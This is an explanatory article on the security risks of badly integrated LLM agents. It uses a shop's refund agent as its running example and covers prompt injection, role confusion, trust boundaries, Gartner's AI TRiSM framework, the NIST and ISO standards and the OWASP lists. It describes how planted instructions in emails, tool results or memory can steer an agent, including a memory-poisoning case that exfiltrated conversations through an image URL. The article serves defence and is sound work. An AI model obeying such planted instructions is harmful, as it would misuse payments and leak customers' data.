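# Security risks of badly integrated LLM agents, and how AI TRiSM manages them

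## How an LLM agent is connected to an application

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop and equips with tools. The model itself only takes in and produces text. When that text contains a request to use a tool, the program carries it out, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, moving money or running code. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) argues that the security risks come from this whole arrangement and not from the model alone. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database. AI TRiSM (trust, risk and security management), a framework from the research firm Gartner, is one way for an organisation to manage such risks.

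For example, an online shop might connect an LLM agent to its support mailbox. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up orders, issues refunds and sends replies, mostly without an employee watching.

### The loop

Suppose a customer emails the shop to say that the lamp in order 4417 arrived broken. The program combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the text of the email into one input, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments, in this case to look up order 4417. The program runs the query, appends the result to the input and sends the longer input back. The model then responds with a second tool call, for a refund of €40. The program appends the payment service's confirmation, and a third call sends the customer a reply. The loop ends when the model's output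 contains no tool call.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own". OpenAI's *Function calling* likewise explains that the developer defines each function by a schema, a formal description of its arguments, and the application's own code executes the call. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), a paper on coding agents, calls the surrounding program the harness and writes the model's proposal as a pair (t, a), where t is the tool's name and a its concrete arguments. Each tool's effect type is read, write or execute. Looking up an order is a read, while the refund and the reply are writes. Because the harness carries out every effect, it is the natural place to control them. Before executing a proposed refund, it can compare the amount with the price paid, or refuse the call.

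In an ordinary refund program, a developer fixes the order of the steps, and a reviewer can read it before the code runs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's sequence of calls emerges while it runs, from whatever the input contains. That input includes documents and tool results the developer never saw, so the customer's email helps determine whether the agent makes a refund call after the lookup.

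### What each part adds

The system prompt is the developer's text at the start of the input. In the shop, it sets the agent's tone and lays out the refund rules. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating it as configuration that an outsider may recover, so it is a poor place for a password. It is also a poor place for a limit on what the agent can do. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for tool-using agents, assumes that natural-language instructions are not a reliable security boundary. Writing "Never refund more than €100" in the system prompt makes a larger refund less likely, but enforcing that rule in the refund code makes it impossible.

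The user message follows the system prompt and contains the request that starts a run. For a coding agent, a developer writes this request. In the shop, the program writes a fixed request to deal with the email and puts the customer's text directly below it, so the input contains a stranger's words before the agent makes its first tool call.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program searches a knowledge base for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. The agent can then answer from the shop's current returns policy or from similar past tickets. This improves accuracy, but it creates a second copy of the data with its own access rules. Kearns (2026) warns in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, a study of an agent in a medical application, that a knowledge base is not guaranteed to have the same access controls as the application's database.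 If someone loads old tickets into the shop's knowledge base, one customer's address can end up in the model's input when the agent handles another customer's email.

Memory consists of notes that the program keeps between runs. These notes let the agent recall a complaint from last month, but they also let old text influence what it does today. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) counts memory records among an agent's inputs, along with the user's prompt, tool results and text that the agent itself generated. For example, if the model summarises a misleading email, the summary goes back into the input with nothing to show that its content came from a stranger.

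Tools connect to real systems with credentials, the keys and tokens that the order database and payment service accept as proof of identity. The program attaches the key to the call, so the model can use it without seeing it. If the shop's payment key can refund any order, so can the agent. The order number in the email does not show that the sender is entitled to a refund. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says of shopping carts that an identifier on a request is no evidence that the agent presenting it may use it, and that the tool's operator has to check ownership on every call. A program that skips the check can become a confused deputy, which uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

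The shop can write each tool itself, or connect to other people's tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to external tools and data. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three components, which are the host, its clients and the servers. The host is the application that contains the agent, and it creates a separate client for each server. A server offers tools or data, such as a courier's parcel tracking. Servers receive only the information they need and cannot read the whole conversation, which stays with the host. The host also enforces permissions and consent. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits in July 2026, when it released the current version.

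This design keeps servers apart from one another, but results from every server enter the same model input, so text from the parcel tracker can influence a later call to the payment server. A March 2026 post treats risk as a property of the session because users routinely combine tools from several servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The standard lets the model find and invoke tools automatically, and it recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A shop can therefore meet the protocol's requirements without giving anyone a way to block calls.

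### Why the model does not separate instructions from data

The program converts all of these parts into tokens, the short units of text that a model processes, and joins them into one sequence. A chat template, a fixed set of formatting rules, marks where each message begins and labels it with a role such as user or tool. Developers train models to give the roles different authority. For example, a model should use a tool result to inform its answer but ignore any commands inside it.

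With a database, by contrast, a developer can keep commands separate from what users type. If the shop's website pastes a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type database syntax that changes the command. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the commands. Developers prevent it with a parameterised query. They send the command with a placeholder, `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ?`, and supply the order number separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value, so it can't change the structure of the command.

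A prompt has no equivalent of that question mark. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equally complete fix.

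Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give the difficulty a mathematical form. A model maps each token to a vector by the same function, whoever wrote the token, and attaches no tag of origin. Take one of the model's internal representations and guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely beforehand. The best possible guess is wrong with probability

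P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two distributions of representations lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guess fails 1% of the time, and only complete separation brings the error to zero. For single tokens the overlap is obvious, since words like "the" and "should" occur in instructions and data alike. For the deeper representations, which also carry context, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not derive it. A good deal rests on that assumption.

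Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that modern chat templates use special tokens that message content can never contain; if an email includes the same characters, the program converts them into ordinary tokens. In principle, a model could therefore identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last special token, and a two-layer network is enough to do this. But training does not force a model to learn that rule. Short requests usually come from users and blocks of structured data usually come from tools, so guessing from appearance works almost as well on the training data. Edelman and colleagues found that models rely on mixtures of such cues, and that recent commercial models still often mistake text in a tool result for a user message.

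Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, observed the same failure inside a model. They wrapped identical web text in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to read the role from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. It scored passages in the style of the model's own reasoning as 85% reasoning with correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the labels marked the entire conversation as user text. These figures come from one small open model, though Ye and colleagues report similar confusion in others.

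So the theorem may be less general than it looks, but its practical conclusion still holds. Better training can make the confusion rarer, but a shop cannot design its refund controls as if it never happens. Attackers exploit this confusion through indirect prompt injection, planting instructions in content that an agent will read. Pant and colleagues exclude from their theorem any system in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool call may proceed.

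### The support agent's trust boundaries

The shop's agent has at least six trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Why trust differs |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox to model input | Emails and attachments | Anyone can write to the address |
| Knowledge base and memory to model input | Policies, old tickets, notes from earlier runs | Staff wrote some of the text and customers wrote the rest |
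| Model to program | Tool calls and their arguments | Text from strangers helped to shape them |
| Program to order database and payment service | Queries and refunds | The credentials identify the shop, not the customer behind the request |
| Program to customer | Replies, links, images | Internal information leaves the company |
| Staff and suppliers to the agent's parts | New prompts, tool descriptions, software versions | One change affects every later run |

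Where the first line falls depends on the application. *Authority Is Not a String* treats the user's request as trusted, because the user of a coding agent is the developer who started it. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, treats user instructions as untrusted by default. The second choice suits the shop, whose customers are strangers entitled only to their own orders. *AgentKernel* also finds that most current agent frameworks leave such crossings unguarded.

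The handoff from model to program matters most for actions, since every refund passes through it. *Authority Is Not a String* treats each tool call as an untrusted request, which the harness checks against permissions stored outside the conversation. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a runtime defence, adds that a model's claim that an action is safe or approved is not a reason to allow it. If the model writes that a manager has authorised the refund, the program should check for that approval in a record the model cannot edit.

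### Improper integration

Kearns studied the vulnerabilities that "improper agent integration" introduces in a medical application. The application's database and user interface already enforced access controls, but its developers had designed them for human users, and an agent that assembled prompts from several data sources created ways to bypass them. Kearns proposes treating the agent as a new user role, subject to the same access controls and logging as people.

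Improper integration means connecting an agent to an application without enforced limits on what it reads, what it may do, where its output goes or who may change its parts. An enforced limit applies no matter what text the model produces. In the shop, a limit on reading restricts the lookup tool to the email sender's orders. A limit on actions allows refunds only to the original payment method and never above the price paid. A limit on output fixes the recipient of the reply and removes images and links that the shop has not approved. A limit on changes controls who can edit the system prompt, write to memory or replace a tool.

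The last two are easy to neglect because neither looks like a permission. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, analyses a past flaw in the ChatGPT app for macOS that involved both. An untrusted document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained the text. The app let outside content change its memory and did not restrict where its output could go.

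These faults differ from faults of the model, such as obeying a planted instruction, misreading the returns policy or inventing an order number. A better model makes those errors rarer, but it doesn't restrict a payment key that can refund every order in the database. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that LLM systems face the threats of ordinary software as well as new ones from the model and its integration.

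Some failures happen without any model error. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical support agent much like the shop's. The agent's owner adds a third-party scheduling component without a thorough review and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent keeps using stored authorisation decisions for account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and poor separation between systems lets the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

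More often the two kinds of fault combine, and the model makes the error while the integration determines how large the loss is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. *Agentao* calls the model unreliable, not malicious, but both place enforcement outside the model. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a forbidden action that the system blocks before execution is not a security violation, whatever led the model to request it.

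That standard is only as good as the rules it relies on. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that checking whether a written policy captures what its owner intended is still an open research problem. For example, the shop's limits would all allow a €40 refund to the original card for a lamp that never broke.

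## What AI TRiSM is and what it asks an organisation to do

A refund limit protects the shop only if people choose a sensible limit, put it into code and notice when it stops working. AI TRiSM is Gartner's way of organising that work. Gartner, which sells research and advice to companies that buy technology, uses the name for both a method of governing AI and a market of products, and this causes much of the confusion about the term. Its *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* defines AI TRiSM as "a framework and set of technical capabilities".

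### How the framework developed

The name AI TRiSM was in use by 2024, the date of both a Gartner page and an academic review cited in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (Raza, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025). Gartner's *Tackling Trust, Risk and Security in AI Models* still gives a definition that reads like a list of techniques: transparency of models and applications, detection of anomalous content, data protection, monitoring and operations, resistance to adversarial attacks, and application security. This is probably the older form of the framework, since its items resemble the headings that academic reviews adopted.

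AI TRiSM in its current form consists of layers, which Gartner set out in a Market Guide, its format for describing a product category to buyers. CIO Influence, a trade publication, dates the guide to February 2025. A second guide, on guardian agents, followed in February 2026. Guardian agents automatically supervise other agents.

The advice became more specific to agents in May 2026, when Gartner (2026) warned companies against applying the same governance to every agent and tied the required controls to how much an agent does on its own. At the highest level of autonomy, an agent acts without prior approval, and people review exceptions, logs and overall results. For such agents Gartner wants continuous monitoring, enforced limits, fast rollback, a named owner and circuit breakers, which halt the agent when a measured value crosses a threshold. According to Security Point Break (2026),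 a security blog, the question used to be only whether an agent was approved, and now it is what kind of agent a company has. The shop's agent belongs at the highest level because it pays refunds mostly without an employee watching. If it only drafted replies for staff to send, it would need far fewer controls.

### What happens in each layer

Monitaur's *Market guide for AI trust, risk, and security management (TRiSM)*, a vendor's page that reproduces some of Gartner's text, lists four layers. The upper two, AI governance and AI runtime inspection and enforcement, are new to AI, and their products are partly merging into one market. Companies also need the lower two, information governance and infrastructure and stack, for their other software. Gartner's own web page lists five "technology functions", and PointGuard AI, another vendor, lists five layers. These lists differ from Monitaur's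 only in counting traditional technology protection, meaning security that isn't specific to AI.

AI governance starts with a list of everything in the company that uses AI. NordLayer, a network-security company, says the list should cover AI features in purchased software, RAG systems built in-house, agents, and tools that staff use without telling anyone. Someone then classifies each item by risk, validates it and approves it before it goes live. The evidence consists of the list, the risk classifications and the approvals. Raza and colleagues would add numbered versions of prompts, models and tool lists, with change tickets and a point to roll back to. The shop would have a record that its agent runs a particular prompt with four particular tools, that the head of customer service owns the agent, and that finance approved the refund rule.

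The runtime layer works on live traffic, which for an agent includes tool calls as well as input and output text. Palo Alto Networks' *A Guide to AI TRiSM* places a policy engine in this layer, a program that checks each interaction against the company's rules and escalates what looks risky. If an agent requests a refund of €180 for a €40 lamp, the engine detects that the amount exceeds the price, blocks the call and records the order, the rule and the refusal. Security MEA's *Mitigate Emerging Risks and Security Threats from AI Agents* describes the wider evidence this layer should produce: a map of what agents do and where information flows, an audit trail that nobody can alter, and a list of flagged anomalies. The layer covers both inspection and enforcement, and the difference is important for payments because a product that only inspects will report the €180 refund after the money has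 left.

Information governance covers the company's data and the permissions on it. Staff classify the data, decide who may read it and set how long to keep it, so that AI systems "access only approved and properly classified data", as the AI security company Mindgard puts it. In the shop, each old support ticket would record which customer wrote it, and the search would return it only when the agent is handling that customer's email. The evidence for this work is a data map, a table of permissions and records of deletion.

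The infrastructure layer covers the machines, networks and cloud accounts the agent runs on. Mindgard lists endpoint, network and cloud protections. Raza and colleagues describe more specific measures, such as running untrusted code in a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses it can reach, and keeping a software bill of materials, which is an inventory of a program's components. Configuration records and suppliers' attestations show whether the work was done. Traditional protection covers the measures the shop already needed before it had an agent, including staff logins, security updates and backups, along with their usual logs.

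The four limits from the definition of improper integration fit this scheme fairly well, though not exactly. The limit on what the agent reads belongs to information governance, the limits on its actions and output belong to runtime enforcement, and the limit on who may change its parts belongs to AI governance. But if the shop's developers write the refund cap into the payment code, the cap is arguably plain application security and would go in the bottom layer. The cap works equally well in either layer, but a company that buys a product for each layer might pay twice for the same check.

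### Gartner's order of work

Gartner recommends five steps. A company first assigns accountability and writes its policies. Second, it finds and lists its AI applications. Third, it improves how it classifies and protects data and manages access. Fourth, it installs technology to enforce the policies. The fifth step is continuous governance, monitoring, validation, testing and compliance.

The order matters because without an owner, nobody can decide whether €100 is the right refund limit, and nobody has the authority to switch the agent off outside working hours. Without an inventory, the organisation applies its rules only to the agents someone remembers. Gartner (2026) predicts that an average global Fortune 500 company will have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, and reports that only 13% of organisations think they have the right governance for them. The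 first figure is a forecast and deserves some caution, but even 1,500 agents would be too many to track from memory.

Gartner calls the data work an important prerequisite for bringing in AI tools. A policy engine can enforce "never send one customer's address to another" only if the data is labelled to show which text is an address and whose it is. A company that installs the engine first will have a rule it can't enforce. Step five is needed because the first four go out of date. Changing the model, adding a courier's tracking tool or rewriting the returns policy can each invalidate an earlier approval.

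The same Gartner page later lists four actions, leaving out both accountability and the inventory. *AI Governance Requires More Than Policies* includes the inventory but not accountability. A company could therefore complete either list without deciding who is accountable. The five-step version is better to follow, and it agrees with Gartner's 2026 position that the organisation remains accountable when an agent acts alone.

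Gartner also says that AI providers and users share responsibility. The model's provider can make the model harder to mislead, but it has no way of knowing that the shop's refunds must go back to the original card.

### The academic versions

Raza and colleagues adapted the framework to systems in which several LLM agents work together. Their version has five pillars.

Explainability means being able to trace which agent did what, with which information, and how the agents influenced one another. ModelOps, short for model operations, manages models and prompts over their lifetime, with automated tests before each release and a way to restore the previous version if something breaks. Application security covers prompt injection, misuse of tools and excess permissions. Model privacy protects personal data, and governance provides human oversight, accountability and records.

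Raza and colleagues describe security more concretely than Gartner does. They include designs in which an agent may only pick from a fixed list of actions, or must settle its plan before it reads anything untrusted. They also warn that adversarial training and asking the user for confirmation give only partial protection. Their privacy pillar is less well suited to an application like the shop's. It focuses heavily on cryptography and differential privacy, which adds noise to training data so that nobody can pick out an individual. The shop doesn't train models, and its risk is that a customer's address enters the wrong prompt. The useful measures for that risk are the simpler ones, such as collecting less data and restricting who may retrieve it.

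The number of pillars has changed from four to five. The first version of *TRiSM for Agentic AI* listed four, with privacy and security combined. The September 2025 version lists five, but its next sentence refers to "these four TRiSM pillars". The journal version also lists five, as does *Trust, Risk, and Security in Agentic AI*, a short survey from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference.

Applied work, including Kearns's on the medical application, uses another set of five principles: governance, trustworthiness, fairness, reliability and data protection. They come from one of Gartner's definitions, which lists them as the results AI TRiSM is supposed to ensure. Developers can use them as goals, but not to decide where to put checks.

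The table lines up the three versions by the work they cover.

| Work to be done | Gartner's layers | Pillars of Raza and colleagues | Five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign owners, set policy, approve use | AI governance | Governance | Governance |
| Test and version models and prompts | Within AI governance | ModelOps | Reliability, in part |
| Check live inputs, tool calls and outputs | Runtime inspection and enforcement | Application security | No counterpart |
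| Classify data and restrict access | Information governance | Model privacy, with access rules also under application security | Data protection |
| Secure machines and networks | Infrastructure and stack; traditional protection | Sandboxing, under application security | No counterpart |
| Explain and trace decisions | Traceability, within AI governance | Explainability | Trustworthiness, in part |
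| Avoid unfair treatment | A stated aim, without a layer | Bias checks, under ModelOps | Fairness |

All three include governance and data protection. They differ most on runtime checks, which have their own layer in Gartner's scheme but are absent from the five principles. A project could report meeting all five principles while its agent holds an unrestricted payment key. Gartner's layers are the most useful of the three for addressing the weaknesses of badly integrated agents, and Raza and colleagues supply much of the technical content that the layers lack.

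### Two proposed metrics

Raza and colleagues also propose two scores. Tool Utilization Efficacy (TUE) is a single number for how correctly and efficiently an agent uses its tools, including whether it selects the right tool and fills in the right parameters. The Component Synergy Score (CSS), for systems of several agents, counts or weights the effective interactions between them. Raza and colleagues define CSS in words, so two teams could calculate it differently and still follow the definition.

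They treat TUE as one example of a composite metric, and give a general formula for such metrics:

M = Σ wᵢMᵢ

The sum combines four scores Mᵢ, for trustworthiness, explainability, performance for the user and coordination, all on a common scale. Each weight wᵢ reflects how much that score matters in a given application. Security counts only as part of trustworthiness, which includes how often the agent breaks safety rules. With equal weights, an agent that scores 0.2 on trustworthiness and a perfect 1 on everything else still reaches 0.8. Raza and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend publishing the separate scores alongside the total.

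Their trustworthiness score has a stranger shape:

T = (C + R + I) / S

C is the credibility of the agent's output, R its reliability, I its alignment with the user, and S its "self-orientation", the degree to which it pursues its own goals over the user's. If C, R and I are each 0.9 and S is 0.1, T is 27. Raising C to 1 would increase T only to 28, while halving S would double it to 54. T therefore depends much more on S than on the other three, and S is the hardest of the four to measure in a language model.

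Neither TUE nor CSS measures security. If the shop's agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a week and 999 are correct, any average over calls will look excellent, even if the remaining call sends a customer's address to an attacker. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, would be 100% if the attacker tried once. CSS could even rise when an attack succeeds, because if one agent passes a planted instruction to a second and the second acts on it, the two have interacted effectively.

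TUE and CSS are both proposals. Raza and colleagues suggest testing measures of coordination on ChatDev and MetaGPT, two systems in which groups of agents write software. They acknowledge that researchers have not agreed how to measure safe operation under TRiSM, and that many of its controls lack validation outside the laboratory. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) attributes the two scores to the Agentic Application Evaluation Framework and calculates them from different measurements. In that paper, TUE depends on how accurately an agent selects tools and how efficiently it uses them, with a penalty for unnecessary calls. CSS includes how often one component makes effective use of another's output. A supplier who quotes a TUE of 0.95 should therefore also give the formula.

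### Comparison with the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

Two public documents partly overlap with AI TRiSM. One is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard that sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Raza and colleagues map their pillars to version 1.0 of the AI RMF and the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 42001.

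The review's mapping of TRiSM to the standards needs checking before anyone relies on it. An earlier version advised organisations to adopt the AI RMF's "Govern" and "Explain" functions, but the AI RMF has no Explain function. Its four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which the September 2025 version lists correctly, and it treats explainability as one characteristic of a trustworthy system. The September 2025 version still contains other errors. It lists ISO/IEC 24029-1 under explainability, although elsewhere it correctly describes that standard as one for assessing robustness. It also cites Article 52 of the EU AI Act for the labelling of AI-generated media, which was the number in the draft. In the adopted law, that duty is in Article 50. An auditor therefore cannot work from the table alone, but these errors do not undermine the general argument that TRiSM and the standards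 are aligned.

The three documents have different purposes, as the refund limit shows. Under the voluntary AI RMF, the shop would decide who is responsible for refund risk (Govern), work out how the agent could pay the wrong person (Map), test how often this happens (Measure), and then choose and maintain a response (Manage). ISO/IEC 42001 concerns the organisation more than the agent. The shop would need a repeatable process for approving and reviewing such decisions, and records showing that it follows the process. Under AI TRiSM, the shop would also need technology that checks each refund as it happens.

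None of the three contains the rule that the shop must refund only to the original card. The AI RMF addresses more specific risks through profiles, which apply it to one kind of technology. Raza and colleagues draw on NIST's profile for generative AI, which recommends documenting risks and regularly updating the way an organisation measures them. Security Point Break cites a profile for agents by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. That profile warns that an agent's failures can spread through outside systems before a person notices. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing the impact of a single AI system.

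For an audit, ISO/IEC 42001 is the strongest of the three, because an outside body can certify an organisation against its requirements. The AI RMF offers no certification, but its text is free and an auditor can compare a company's documents with it. AI TRiSM has no public list of numbered requirements, so a company's claim that it "complies with AI TRiSM" gives customers very little information. But a company can have a good management system and still run an agent that nobody restrains at runtime. An auditor might find that the shop reviewed its refund policy every quarter and kept the minutes, but never put the limit into the code. AI TRiSM's runtime layer is meant to enforce such limits, and its logs are also useful evidence for ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF.

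### Criticism, and the 80% forecast

The most practical objection to AI TRiSM is that its definition varies. Gartner's main page gives two definitions, one with five qualities and another that adds robustness and efficacy. The number of layers is four or five depending on the version, and there are three different lists of steps. A company can manage this by recording which version it uses, but comparing two companies or products is much harder.

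A second difficulty is that Gartner sells its research, so outsiders mostly meet the Market Guides through vendors who reproduce a passage or offer a copy, usually because they have something to sell. This interest shows in how vendors describe the framework. In CIO Influence, the founder of EnforceAuth, which sells authorisation software, calls AI TRiSM the most rigorous account of what AI governance requires, but finds that "a single gap appears in every layer". The gap is authorisation, which his product provides. The flaws in agents described earlier suggest he is right that authorisation is often missing, but the layers are broad enough for almost any security company to find its own product missing from all of them. *Gartner AI TRiSM*, from the unsigned reference site ai-era, calls the framework self-promoting on Gartner's part, but lists among its strengths that vendors organise around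 it and heads of IT ask for it by name.

The evidence for Gartner's best-known forecast on the subject is also weak. Monitaur and Palo Alto Networks' *Gartner Market Guide* both reproduce its prediction that, through 2026, "at least 80% of unauthorized AI transactions" will come from breaches of a company's own policies, such as oversharing, unacceptable use or misguided AI behaviour, rather than from malicious attacks. Silverfort's *Market Guide for Guardian Agents* quotes a later version that covers only AI agent transactions and runs through 2028. The figure is still 80% despite the later date and narrower subject, so it looks more like a judgement than a count.

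Gartner has not published data that would let anyone check it. Palo Alto Networks mentions a survey of 318 senior executives involved in data security, but that is not a count of transactions. The categories are also difficult to apply. Suppose a stranger's email persuades the shop's agent to reveal another customer's order. The case is malicious because there is an attacker, but the agent also overshared and behaved in a misguided way, which would make it an internal violation. Indirect prompt injection regularly produces such cases, so the result of any count would depend on how they were classified.

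A share of transactions also doesn't measure harm. If eighty replies each reveal a delivery date to the wrong customer and twenty attacks each empty an account, the forecast is correct, but the attacks do more harm. TechTarget's *Understanding the AI trust, risk and security management market* (2025), a download page for the Gartner guide, describes malicious attacks as rare, which a reader could easily take as a reason to put off defending against them. The sounder lesson is that many leaks happen without an attacker. The shop's knowledge base can leak an address that way, and a product that only looks for attacks will miss it.

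Gartner is right that many organisations still manage AI through policies, training and cautious rollouts, which set out an intention but do not check what a system does while it runs. The case for checking at runtime is stronger for agents than for most software, because nobody can review their tool calls in advance. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* and the other systems papers discussed earlier reach the same conclusion on technical grounds, and they have no framework to sell. A rule that the program enforces also stops a bad refund whether an attacker, a careless employee or a model error caused it, so the shop does not need to know which of the three accounts for 80% of the trouble.

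AI TRiSM gives the shop a reasonable order of work and a place to record who owns each control. It lacks evidence of its own that companies which adopt it suffer fewer losses. Only tests of a particular control can show whether it stops a particular attack.

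## Finding the risks and deciding which come first

Before the shop tests any control, it has to work out what its agent could do wrong and which failures would do the most harm. Gartner classes this as governance work, and it starts from the AI inventory.

### From an inventory to a list of harms

To be useful for finding risks, an inventory entry needs to list the data the agent reads, the tools it can call and the credentials behind each tool, as well as the agent's name and owner. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, a security vendor's blog post, suggests asking whether each AI component can call tools or other systems, whether it retains anything between sessions, and what it can write to, including anything downstream.

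The shop's agent has four tools, for looking up orders, making refunds, sending replies and tracking parcels. It can write to the payment service, customers' inboxes and its own memory, which persists between runs. Its database login lets it read every order and its payment key lets it refund any of them, but the system prompt doesn't show either permission.

Some agents will be missing from the inventory. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) reports that security experts found many organisations running agents that their IT and security teams didn't know about. If an employee connects the support mailbox to a personal AI assistant, the shop has a second agent that reads the same emails without any of the first agent's limits.

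Once the shop has its inventory, it can list what it needs to protect: the money in its payment account, its customers' addresses and order histories, the promises it makes in its replies, and its budget for model calls. Then it lists who might cause harm. Anyone with an email address can write to the agent. Someone who breaks into the courier's systems can change what the parcel tracker returns, and a member of staff can edit the returns policy in the knowledge base. A lot of harm can also happen without an attacker, such as when a search for similar tickets brings up another customer's address.

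The entry points are the trust boundaries where outside text or new software comes in. Citadelo, a security-testing firm, advises companies to map every place where untrusted content reaches the model and to determine the worst outcome at each one if that content contained malicious instructions. For the shop's mailbox, this is probably a large refund to a stranger, and for the knowledge base it is a leak of personal data.

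### The two OWASP lists

A published checklist helps the shop find risks that its staff did not think of. The most widely used ones come from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation. OWASP released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and its current Top 10 for LLM Applications in August 2026 (OWASP, 2026). Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that the LLM list covers a model used as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that can act, with tools, memory between sessions and effects on other systems. The shop's agent fits both descriptions, so the shop needs both lists.

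This is the LLM list in OWASP's order. Some press accounts differ: ReversingLabs, a software-security company, names misinformation before unbounded consumption.

| 2026 | 2025 | Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data or credentials leave through an unauthorised channel |
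| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The agent has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A third-party model, dataset or software package is faulty or hostile |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data that shapes the model or its answers |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up computing time or money without a limit |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a wrong but credible answer |
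| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | An outsider recovers the system prompt, tool descriptions or similar text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search behind RAG returns poisoned text or someone else's documents |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it |

The agentic list overlaps with it heavily. Sorted by the limit whose absence does the most damage, the twenty entries look like this:

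| Missing limit | LLM Applications 2026 | Agentic Applications |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Prompt injection; vector and embedding weaknesses | Agent goal hijack; insecure inter-agent communication |
| What it may do | Excessive agency; unbounded consumption | Tool misuse and exploitation; identity and privilege abuse; rogue agents |
| Where its output goes | Sensitive information disclosure; misinformation; hidden context exposure; improper output handling | Unexpected code execution; cascading failures; human-agent trust exploitation |
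| Who may change its parts | Supply chain; data and model poisoning | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities; memory and context poisoning |

Several of these placements are judgement calls. Sensitive information disclosure could just as well go in the top row, because an agent cannot leak an address it never read. Cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others, depend on both where output goes and what the receiving agents may do. Misinformation fits least well, because the limits cannot make the model's answers correct and can only stop a wrong answer from turning into a wrong action. In an example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a vulnerability and files it as critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

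The bottom row needs different work from the rest. The Chinese-language overview *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026) finds that the defences for six of the LLM entries operate on a single request, for instance by checking permissions or output. Those defences don't replace checks on where a model, a tool or a stored document came from. For example, the shop could inspect every refund correctly and still install a compromised parcel tracker.

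### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions of the LLM list relied on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort. The incident evidence counted for 25% of the ranking and the practitioners' vote for 75%. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to reflect a consensus, which one noisy year of data could wrongly overrule.

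They also say the quarter weight is enough to move an entry by a tier where votes and evidence are far apart. It is not clear how they calculated the result. Voters put prompt injection first, but it would have fallen out of the top ten on raw incident counts, so it ranked eleventh at best. A weighted average of the two ranks would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti reports that the vote and incidents fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, so it would presumably score 2 and take first place instead. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote totals in which prompt injection led by a wide margin, or adjusted the result by judgement.

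According to TechRepublic, the agentic list was instead built from real incidents. More than 100 security researchers contributed, and experts from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated the result. TechRepublic gives no counts or weights, so the list's numbers are better treated as labels than as an order of priority.

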